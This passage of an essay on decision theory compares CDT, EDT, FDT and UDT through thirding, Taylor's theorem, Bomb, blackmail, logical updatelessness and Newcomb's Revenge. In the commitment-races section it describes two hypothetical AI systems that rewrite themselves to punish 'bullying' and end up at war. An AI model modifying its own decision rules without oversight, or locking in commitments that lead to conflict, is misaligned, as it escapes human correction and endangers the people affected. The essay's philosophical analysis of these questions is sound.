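Her rule for forming these probabilities is called thirding, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings would follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake.

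If the driver were a halfer, she would give the first exit a probability of 2/3. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so under CDT she would abandon the best plan. Thirding can lead to the worse choice under EDT, as Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). In one example, choosing "left" pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and choosing "right" pays $2 at each of the two wakings if it landed tails. Before the coin is tossed, the expected value of left is $2.50 and that of right is $2. An evidential thirder who has been woken values left at 1/3 × $5, or about $1.67, and right at 2/3 × $4, or about $2.67. The thirder counts the second waking twice, first by making tails more probable and then by treating the choice as evidence of what happens at both wakings. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) accordingly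 pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving.

### Taylor's theorem

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved that the driver's case is typical. Her *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* relates the policies that an updateless agent would choose to those that a CDT agent could follow. (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.)

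In her setting, the world moves through a series of states until it reaches one where the run ends and the agent receives some utility. In each earlier state, the agent makes an observation and acts. The agent has no memory, so its policy assigns probabilities to acts based only on the current observation. Several states can produce the same observation, and every run must have a finite expected length. Newcomb's problem fits if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the agent then chooses in two states, one simulated and one real, with the same observation.

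For a given policy, let N(s) be the average number of times that a run passes through state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of doing a in state s and following the policy on every later occasion. The theorem says that if a policy has the highest expected utility *ex ante*, then any act a that it ever assigns to an observation maximizes

Σₛ N(s) · Q(s, a)

where the sum covers the states that produce the observation. Dividing each N(s) by their total gives the thirder's probabilities, so a CDT agent who is a thirder would rank the acts in exactly this way. She can therefore follow the best policy without wanting to depart from it.

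The proof works by shifting a small amount of probability from one act to another after some observation. Expected utility then changes by almost exactly the amount shifted times the difference between the two acts' sums. So the best policy never gives any probability to an act with a lower sum than another available act, because a small shift toward the better act would improve the policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same thing for problems of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something she once knew or did. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer made the result exact in 2022, and Cooper and colleagues restate their theorem. In a problem where all dependence comes from exact copies of the agent, a CDT thirder can stick with a policy if and only if no slight shift toward any act would raise the policy's *ex ante* value to first order. *Imperfect-Recall Games*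 adds that at least one policy always meets this condition.

These results explain why two theories with different accounts of control can recommend the same act. But the results assume that the agent can randomize, and Taylor's setting doesn't cover an agent who can simulate the predictor in turn.

### Does every predictor count as a simulator?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent could reason this way about predictors that don't run a copy of her. They start with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. She could model it as tossing a coin, simulating her on tails, and filling the box at random on heads. A thirder then gives herself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and a halfer 1/4. Both are far above 1/1001, so the dispute doesn't affect her choice here.

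They extend the method to every problem in which the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. In each one, a CDT agent can follow the best policy if she has a suitable set of beliefs about where she is. In some problems where the other parties' behaviour jumps suddenly as her policy changes, no reasonable set of beliefs allows this.

I find this less persuasive than the original argument. An agent has evidence that she may be in a simulation if she knows that the predictor runs them, but not if she knows only that its forecasts match her choices. One possible justification Cooper and colleagues offer is that she should identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does. But they also acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. They evaluate a policy as EDT would, by treating it as evidence. Their method can therefore recommend one-boxing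 against a predictor who reads genes, if the agent's policy is evidence of her genes, whereas FDT recommends two-boxing.

### When separate choices settle on a worse pattern

The argument from Taylor's theorem doesn't work in reverse. A CDT agent can be content with a policy that is far from the best, because she considers changing only her action on this occasion.

Suppose that the predictor runs two simulations and fills box B only if both take one box. The agent could be either simulation or the real person, so she gives herself a 2/3 chance of being simulated. If she expects the other two to take one box, taking one box herself is better by

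2/3 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,000 ≈ $666,333

If she expects the others to take both boxes, her choice can't get box B filled even if she is a simulation. One-boxing would then only risk losing $1,000, so she two-boxes. Each of the three has good reason to two-box given what she expects of the others, and the real person leaves with $1,000. An updateless agent compares whole policies and one-boxes, because one-boxing everywhere is worth $1,000,000.

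In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the choice that most of them make. If everyone is sure to take one box, a single simulated agent can't change the prediction by switching, so each has a reason to take both boxes. The agent does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and two boxes otherwise. The real person can then expect $1,000,000.08, and neither act looks better to an agent who doesn't know whether she is the real person or one of the simulations. But by Neal's formula, there is also no reason to switch if everyone takes both boxes, in which case the real person gets $1,000.

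According to Neal, the extra eight cents refutes the idea that the person and her simulations must make the same choice. It does show that they can act differently. But all four follow the same policy of randomizing, and under UDT the agent chooses a policy rather than an individual act.

Cooper and colleagues give a case in which even the worst policy passes the causal test. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what the majority did, with a 1/6 chance of doing the opposite. Dorothea does best by cooperating with probability 0.88 and worst with probability 0.36. A CDT thirder can stick with either, because slightly changing the probability at either point makes almost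 no difference to how well she does. She can also stick with always defecting.

So the best policy can be consistent with the causal argument even when the argument doesn't lead the agent to it. She might still reach it if she had good reason to expect the other runs to follow it, but she can't get that reason from CDT. With one simulation the problem doesn't arise, because one-boxing is better by $499,500 whatever she expects the other run to do.

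### Armstrong's linked decisions

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong proposed anthropic decision theory, which does not use a probability of being the simulation. An agent identifies the decisions linked to hers, such as those of identical copies, and chooses as if she controlled them all. She weights the possible worlds by their ordinary probabilities, ignoring who she might be within them.

In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, an agent who follows functional or updateless decision theory makes one choice for both her brain and the simulation. She compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both take one box with the $1,000 she gets if both take two. In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver likewise chooses the probability p of continuing that directly maximizes his expected payoff, 4p − 3p², which gives p = 2/3. If Newcomb's predictor runs two simulations and requires both to take one box, the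 agent's decision and those of both simulations still change together, so she doesn't have to settle for $1,000.

Armstrong also used his theory to explain why thirders and halfers disagree about bets. Suppose that each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at price x, she loses x on heads and gains 2 × (1 − x) over the two wakings on tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should buy whenever x is below 2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should buy only when x is below 1/2, as a halfer would. Her values determine which bets she accepts, without her having to decide how probable heads is now that she is awake.

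Under this theory, even an agent who cares only about money she will hold herself has a reason to one-box, because if she is the real person, her linked decision also filled the box. In the causal argument, she could affect only one of the two runs, so she needed some concern for the person outside. But a two-boxer who accepted that argument because it treated the runs as separate has no such reason to accept Armstrong's, in which the agent chooses as though she controlled both.

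## What should the agent do once she knows the prediction?

An agent can learn the prediction before she chooses, either by seeing it or by working it out. If the boxes are transparent, FDT and UDT imply that she should leave behind a thousand dollars she can see. Critics have devised cases in which she would lose far more by following the same reasoning. An agent with a powerful enough computer could also work out the prediction by running the predictor's program, and then even UDT can lead her to take both boxes.

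### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing in Left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

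CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if Fiona's function output "Left" when she saw the bomb, the simulation would have taken Left too. There would then be no bomb, and she would save $100. If L is how bad burning to death would be for her, measured in dollars, the two policies cost her

- Right: $100
- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × L

Left is better unless L is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times what the whole world produces in a year. Judged *ex ante*, the risk of dying is much smaller than the risk people accept when they drive across town to save a few dollars, but the agent can already see the bomb when she chooses.

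MacAskill argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Someone might object that a good Bayesian is never certain of any fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent assigns probability 1 to her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover agents who are nearly certain.

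An agent who follows FDT already violates this principle when she leaves the visible thousand dollars, or when she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. In Bomb, violating it means losing her life rather than $1,000.

### Judging the policy

Demski defended FDT in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He argued that the description of Bomb specifies the probability that the predictor errs, so we should judge the agent by how well her policy does given that probability. He compared an agent who objects to taking Left because she can see the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then calls the bet irrational.

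The comparison is incomplete because the gambler's money is gone, while the agent can still take Right and live. She is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't paid yet, and who could walk away without anyone finding out.

This defence still applies if we stipulate that the agent is certain of the facts, because it doesn't depend on her doubting any of them. She knows the bomb is there and takes Left because the best policy requires it. A defender who says this must reject Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill regards that principle as one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, but he doesn't derive it from anything his opponents accept.

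He also objected that judging choices by prior beliefs gives silly results in ordinary life. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By her prior beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski replied that the agent should use her prior to compare policies. "Eat whichever you turn out to prefer" does better by her prior than "eat avocado whatever happens", so she eats the hummus. This reply succeeds. An updateless agent and an agent who updates make the same choice here, as they do with the balls drawn from Dai's urn.

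### How much does the rarity of the case matter?

Demski added that FDT gives the bomb almost no weight because the situation almost never arises. This accurately describes the policy calculation, but it isn't a separate reason for taking Left. The critic who raised the gene objection in 2026 answered that the case's rarity doesn't matter to an agent who knows she is in it.

A real person who found such a note would have good reason to doubt it, because a forgery, a practical joke or a hallucination would be far more likely than one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. But this doubt would give her no reason to take Left, and MacAskill rules it out by stipulation.

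The critic has another case in which the agent's predicament is not rare at all. Everybody in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and wakes the agent only if it predicts that she would. Let W be the value to her of waking up and C the cost of cutting off her leg. The two policies are worth

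- Cutting off the leg: 0.999 × (W − C)
- Keeping it: 0.001 × W

FDT recommends using the knife unless losing the leg would cancel out about 99.9% of the value of waking. An agent who follows FDT in Bomb will almost certainly never see a bomb, but here she will almost certainly wake up and have to use the knife.

Defenders can say that the leg case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a greater loss. In both cases, the agent gets something precious only because she would later give something up for it, and by then she already has it. Defenders who think a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay the driver should accept the leg case as well. Critics can instead take the comparison as a reason to doubt that a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay.

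### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. One commenter on his essay noticed that this matters. The table assumes that the agent takes Left whenever she sees that it is empty.

| Her policy on seeing a bomb | The simulation saw a bomb | The simulation saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | She burns with probability 10⁻²⁴ | She burns with probability 10⁻²⁴ |
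| Take Right | She pays $100, unless the predictor errs | She pays $100 with probability 10⁻²⁴ |

If the simulation saw an empty box, taking Right on seeing a bomb is clearly the better policy, and UDT agrees with CDT and EDT. The theories disagree only if the simulation saw a bomb. The proposer of pragmatic FDT adds that the agent can learn something from the note only if the predictor worked out how she would respond to reading it. A predictor who wrote the note before running the simulation wouldn't yet know whether there would be a bomb.

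But if the simulation saw a bomb and a note, the agent may be the simulation herself. Whether this gives even a CDT agent a reason to take Left depends on what she expects the other run to do. Suppose she expects it to take Right, thinks she is equally likely to be either, and cares about the real person. Taking Left would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation, but she would burn if she is the real person, so she takes Right. Now suppose she is sure she always takes Left. The real person then almost never sees a bomb, so seeing one is nearly conclusive evidence that she is the simulation. Taking Right would put a bomb in front of a person who is going to take Left, so she takes Left.

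A selfish agent who may be the simulation decides as though she were real, so she takes Right. Another commenter pointed out that before opening her eyes, even this agent would want to commit to taking Left. The first commenter replied that the agent hadn't made that commitment, and that they did not see how to show that her selfish values were mistaken.

None of this helps an agent who is certain that she is the real person. MacAskill says that taking Left will certainly burn her to death, which isn't true of a simulation whose choice only determines where the predictor puts a bomb. The appeal to the best policy is the only reply to Bomb that is consistent with everything he stipulates.

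### Blackmail for a dollar

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection with a smaller sum in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an agent who has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The agent is certain she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody in future.

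Schwarz thinks an agent facing blackmail should obviously pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because a blackmailer who predicts reliably rarely threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed, so she can no longer choose to avoid it. But he concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Whether FDT recommends paying depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Let R be the cost of ruin, and e the probability that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens somebody who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs e × R on average, and paying costs about $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better only when e is below one in a million. Against a blackmailer who makes this mistake 1% of the time, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, so Fiona would pay the dollar.

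Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT evaluates refusing by what happens in histories where nobody threatens the agent, since she never refuses anything in them. FDT's defenders can reply that her decision function has an output for the input "somebody is blackmailing me" even if that input never arrives, just as a calculator has answers for sums that nobody enters. This explains how the evaluation makes sense, but it doesn't show that an agent who has received the threat should still care about those histories.

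According to Schwarz, an agent can be hard to blackmail without following FDT. If she is proud or vengeful enough to prefer ruin to giving in, she should refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. When she refuses, she gets something she wants at that moment. If she has no pride and wants only to keep her money and reputation, she should pay according to CDT but refuse according to FDT.

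### Are these disputes about keeping commitments?

The proposer of pragmatic FDT argues that Bomb has the same structure as extortion. An attacker can encrypt a company's files, and the company can then pay $100 to recover them or refuse and take a heavy loss. A refusal is also bad for the attacker, who has wasted an attack and risks arrest. So the attacker predicts the company's response first, and attacks only if it would pay. A company that would refuse almost never suffers an attack, but once in a trillion trillion times the attacker predicts wrongly and the company loses its files.

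The proposer thinks a problem becomes a two-player game whenever the predictor acts on what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People who would reject a low offer tend to receive better ones, although they lose money if they get a low offer and reject it. Critics of FDT judge what the agent does in the rare case where the threat to reject fails, while defenders judge the policy of making the threat. The proposer doubts that the word "rational" settles which side is right, and sees this as an old dispute in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that no longer benefits the person who made it.

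The attacker in the extortion story has a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks, since the predictor gains nothing by sparing people who would take Left. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it may affect our intuitions, because refusing to pay an extortionist can look like standing up to a bully, and in Bomb there is nobody to stand up to.

The 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* treats these choices as loyalty to one's past self. In its version of Bomb, the safe box releases glitter that takes hours to clean up. The agent weeps and reaches for the glitter, but then takes the bomb because her past self would have committed her to it. A defender of this view can accept Guaranteed Payoffs as a principle of rational choice and still recommend Left on other grounds.

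But MacAskill's predictor is long dead and may have run her simulation before the agent was born. If so, a CDT agent would never have had a causal reason to commit herself to Left. The commitment would seem worth making only to someone who already thinks that she and the simulation make a single choice.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute, rather than a detailed simulation. The boxes are closed, and the agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

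1. The agent runs the predictor's program and deduces what she predicted.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1, and supposing that the agent takes one box or two doesn't change it.
3. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the prediction was, and the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can foresee steps 1 to 3 without knowing any details of the simulation. She predicts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.

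The agent correctly deduces that the opaque box is empty, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,000. If she had not been able to simulate the predictor, she might have left with $1 million.

This is surprising because UDT recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see a million dollars in the box. She still gives weight to histories in which the box is empty. But the result of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact. If her mathematical intuition assigns probability 1 to every fact it can prove, she has no alternative histories to weigh, even if she keeps her prior beliefs about the physical world.

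FDT would recommend one-boxing if there were an arrow from Fiona's function to the prediction. To use that arrow, she would have to suppose that the predictor's program gave a different output from the one she has just calculated.

A version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor and the agent both search for proofs shows which kind of foresight matters. The predictor looks through proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, up to some length, and fills the box if she finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent searches through much longer proofs, but only in Peano arithmetic, a weaker system. It looks for an act that it can prove leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first act it finds.

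The agent can prove whether the box is full or empty by working through the predictor's whole search. She takes both boxes in either case, getting $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent takes both boxes either way, and so leaves the box empty.

The result changes if the agent uses set theory with the limited search and the predictor uses arithmetic with the long one. The agent can then prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly, but can't work out her prediction in advance. It proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The agent therefore does better when it knows that the predictor is reliable but doesn't know what she predicted.

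A two-boxer will deny that the agent made a mistake in the first version, since the box was empty when the agent chose. One-boxers have usually looked for a way to make the agent decide before it works out the prediction.

### Ignoring what one has worked out

An agent who is updateless about logical facts chooses her policy using the probabilities she gave to mathematical statements before working them out. Instead of tossing a coin, Omega could check whether some distant digit of π is odd or even. The agent could calculate the digit, and may learn that the result was always going to be the one that costs her $100. She pays anyway, because both results seemed equally likely when she chose her policy.

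*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) proposed a three-stage way to build such an agent from logical induction, which gives probabilities to unproved statements.

1. The agent runs the method for a short time, to get some rough probabilities.
2. It uses these to choose a policy for acting on whatever it later works out.
3. It runs the method for much longer, and does what the policy says about the results.

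At the second stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but she knows that a predictor with enough computing power to reproduce this stage will expect whatever her chosen policy makes her do. So she chooses to one-box and sticks to that choice after deducing the prediction. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that she will one-box, she can do slightly better by taking both boxes at random just under 5% of the time, which adds almost $50 to her expected winnings.

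An agent using the same method pays Omega when the digit of π is too hard to calculate at the first stage. It also refuses to pay when the termite letter arrives in XOR blackmail. In another of Demski's problems, a creator builds an agent and runs it only if it would plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers unpleasant, but better than never existing. If it takes its own existence for granted, it has no reason to plant any. An agent using the method plants them only if it chooses a policy before it can infer that it exists.

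Demski called the method "just a dirty trick", because it doesn't specify how long the first stage should last. If the stage is too long, the agent works out the facts she needed to ignore, and if it is too short, her beliefs are foolish. Suppose Omega's payment depends on whether 6288 + 1048 is odd. An agent who chose her policy before doing any arithmetic, when odd and even seemed equally likely, would hand over $100 for the sake of $10,000 that she would get only if 7336 were odd. Demski also argued that no length solves the troll bridge problem, because the agent eventually finds the proof that crossing leads to disaster. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, was not convinced by that argument.

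Martín Soto argued in another comment that no general rule can determine how long to wait. To know exactly which facts to ignore, the agent would have to think about them, and then she would no longer be ignorant of them. Otherwise she has to be lucky enough to start with the right beliefs. One could add intermediate stages, at each of which the agent chooses how to use the results of the next, but she would still make the earliest choice with the least information.

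### Learning without reacting

In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky said that an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because she reacts to each new fact as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the difficulty is deciding in advance which facts should affect one's actions. An agent who lets a fact affect her actions can respond better to her situation, but other agents may exploit the way she responds. Agents with different priors will choose different facts, and Soto knows of no rule for choosing them that doesn't depend on a prior.

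Another commenter suggested that the agent let her calculations, but not her observations, affect her policy. She would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. She would still take one box when she can see the million, and take Left in Bomb. But if she deduced the prediction by simulating the predictor, she would take both boxes. The commenter accepted that this agent would sometimes lose money, and hoped she could make up for it by binding herself in other ways.

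Soto had two doubts about the compromise. First, philosophers such as W. V. Quine have argued that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world, though this might not matter in practice if agents agreed on how to classify most facts. Second, and more worrying to Soto, other agents might not accept the same restriction. If they can gain by committing before they calculate, an agent who always calculates first will be at a disadvantage.

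*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent would preserve its own way of deciding over time. Earlier work dealt with agents that had to prove their future actions would meet some standard, and Löb's theorem created serious obstacles. The 2025 paper instead sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several that follow versions of UDT.

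### Racing to commit

If agents benefit from settling their policies before learning what others will do, several may try to settle theirs first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. But if both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

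An agent commits "first" here if she commits herself before she learns of the other's commitment, even if the other's came earlier in time. The agent who simulates the predictor is in the position of the second driver, although the predictor made no threat. She already knows what the predictor has done when she decides, so she can only respond to it.

Kokotajlo thinks that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that agents have a motive to do so before they have thought carefully. He imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have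 gained. These rules can divide the same gains differently. When the systems meet many years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and commit to something better. They would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may act before they are wise enough to see the danger. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

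A commenter on Soto's essay explained that deciding never to give in doesn't solve the problem either. If a driver would swerve for someone who never swerves, opponents who can predict this have a reason to become people who never swerve. If she wouldn't swerve even for them, she is one of those people herself, and when two of them meet they crash.

More intelligence might not help. Soto compares two tasks in the board game Go. As a player gets more intelligent, it becomes easier for her to beat a human but no easier to beat an exact copy of herself, because the copy improves at the same rate. He thinks bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, since better reasoners can find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to take a little more than their share.

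Some proposals would make commitments less dangerous by making them conditional. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. It also warns that parties able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands. Under another proposal, a commitment would become binding only after a compulsory delay. When the delay ended, each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others had decided. This could prevent some incompatible commitments, but the agents might then race to confirm first.

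## Do agents who choose this way end up better off?

FDT would have an agent burn to death in Bomb, but its defenders say that people who follow it usually do better than people who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the most important argument for the theory. They expect everyone to agree that it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. If some other theory were correct, loving parents would have a reason to hide the textbooks that teach it.

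Causal theorists can accept that FDT agents often end up richer and still deny that this makes FDT right. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare.

### Acts, dispositions and theories

With the transparent boxes, an agent who sees that box B is full gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. But before the predictor has examined anyone, being disposed to take only box B when it is full is worth $979,010 more than being disposed to take both boxes regardless. Neither theory leaves agents better off across all possible problems, because somebody could always pay a million dollars to everyone who follows CDT, or to everyone who follows FDT.

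In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes judging a decision theory by how well its agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test because they take the thousand dollars they can see and pay the dollar the blackmailer demands. Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his test is the right one.

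Commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argued that anyone who states a decision problem should also specify a way of predictably putting agents into it. This rule favours judging dispositions. Under it, "You see a full box" is only part of a problem, and the rest describes how the predictor fills boxes. The rule is sensible for an engineer testing designs, but it faces the same objection as his defence of taking Left in Bomb, because the agent has already seen what is in the box.

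### Judging acts and judging procedures

MacAskill compares the question to chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she plays better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early, than if she thinks only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and also advise people to follow simple rules, such as almost never lying. Philosophers call the standard for judging acts a "criterion of rightness" and the method for choosing them a "decision procedure".

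According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness, while the argument from utility mostly concerns which decision procedure would serve an agent best over her life. He adds that this depends on the world she lives in. If a long-dead predictor had filled two boxes and MacAskill didn't know their contents, he would hope that his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he had looked inside and she hadn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would prefer her to follow anything else. The best procedure for a human would probably be a collection of shortcuts, because nobody has time to work through any of these theories at every moment.

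These examples also reveal a weakness in the argument about the daughter, which relies on what would be good news to learn about her. EDT evaluates acts by that standard, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept it.

MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right kind of person to be. You benefit from being a cooperator if other people can tell that you are one or will deal with you again. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because one is about an act and the other is about a character.

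Levinstein and Soares say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT tells an agent which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have. FDT's defenders therefore can't agree that the theory is only about procedures. They need a reason to think that an act is rational when it comes from the most profitable disposition. The argument from precommitment was meant to supply one, but a causal theorist can reject its central principle.

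### Fair problems

No theory does best in every problem, so Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what they call fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

They developed this idea partly to answer causal theorists who say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. A rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet does badly in most situations, but it does very well if a predictor pays only the people who follow it. Nobody would take those payments as evidence for the rule, and causal theorists say the same about the million in box B.

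Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will do. She would fill the box for a CDT agent who reliably took one box, whatever the reason. In their words, she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". A causal theorist will answer that punishing two-boxers is punishing rational agents, because taking both boxes is the rational act.

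The dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the causal theorist's position. A teacher of causal decision theory explains that experts in avoiding shocks are the ones who put their fingers into certain electrical outlets and get shocked. Children, animals and first-year students, whom the teacher calls irrational, keep their fingers out and stay safe. The joke shows how odd the position sounds, but two-boxers already accept that they will leave with less money.

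Yudkowsky and Soares admit they lack a full definition of fairness. Suppose someone owns a copy of Fiona, the FDT agent, and punishes anybody who does the same thing as the copy. The penalty depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while Carl, the CDT agent, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to Fiona, and would compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of Carl. But they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

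Schwarz objects that even the informal definition of a fair problem isn't neutral between decision theories, because which problems count as fair varies with the meaning of "depends". If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that her behaviour influences the outcome, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her payoff also depends on the contents of a box, which she cannot affect. He found no neutral reading on which FDT always does best.

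We could instead call a problem fair when the agent's expected payoff depends only on her policy. No theory could then do better on a fair problem than one that always chose the most profitable policy. But this would be true by definition, so it would give a two-boxer no new reason to change her mind.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz used a case called Newcomb's Revenge to challenge the claim that one-boxers do better overall. In 2026, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who also raised the gene objection, used the case against FDT. An agent again chooses between one box and two, and she knows how this predictor works. He simulated her facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the simulated agent took both boxes.

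| | The simulated agent one-boxes | The simulated agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The real agent one-boxes | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The real agent two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Fiona one-boxes in the ordinary problem, so she finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000. Carl leaves with $1,001,000.

The reply *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) points out that this result requires the predictor to deceive the simulated agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge told her that she might be a simulation, FDT would recommend two-boxing to both the simulated and the real agent, and Fiona would get $1,001,000 too. The reply adds that if we allow deception, we can just as easily invent "Newcomb's Apology", in which a predictor runs the same simulation but fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. Fiona then gets $1,001,000 and Carl gets $1,000. If the two cases deserve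 equal weight, they cancel out, and only problems without this kind of deception can distinguish the theories.

The reply gives no strong reason for equal weights. In a world with many vengeful predictors and no apologetic ones, it would be better to be Carl. But Newcomb's Revenge doesn't refute what Yudkowsky and Soares claimed in 2017. They had already mentioned a mind reader who pays people for being disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and they excluded the case because the agent is punished for what she would do in a different problem.

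A causal theorist can't cancel Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor filled the box only when she expected the agent to take both boxes in that very problem, Fiona would take both boxes and do as well as Carl. As one reader of the reply noticed, FDT adapts when the rewards for an act are reversed, as long as the agent knows about the reversal.

In the discussion, the reply's author also conceded to another reader that an FDT agent who might face either problem can't treat Newcomb's problem in isolation. When somebody describes the ordinary problem to Fiona, she may be the simulation in Newcomb's Revenge. One-boxing is better by $999,000 in the ordinary problem, and two-boxing is better by $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. If the predictors are perfect, she should therefore two-box if she thinks Newcomb's Revenge is at least about as likely as the ordinary problem. As with No-mega,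 her choice depends on her beliefs about predictors who may not exist.

### A dollar for a coin

Critics of CDT have also looked for cases in which causal agents do badly by standards that causal theorists might accept. One is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. As in the Olympus case, Death has already predicted perfectly where the agent will be, but here she can only stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In the version Levinstein and Soares use, survival is worth $1,000 to her and fleeing costs $1.

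A CDT agent can't settle on a plan. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she believes Death will be there, so fleeing looks better. If she expects to flee, staying looks better. On Joyce's account, she deliberates until she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, at which point neither option looks better. Fiona stays, because Death will find her in either city and staying saves her the dollar.

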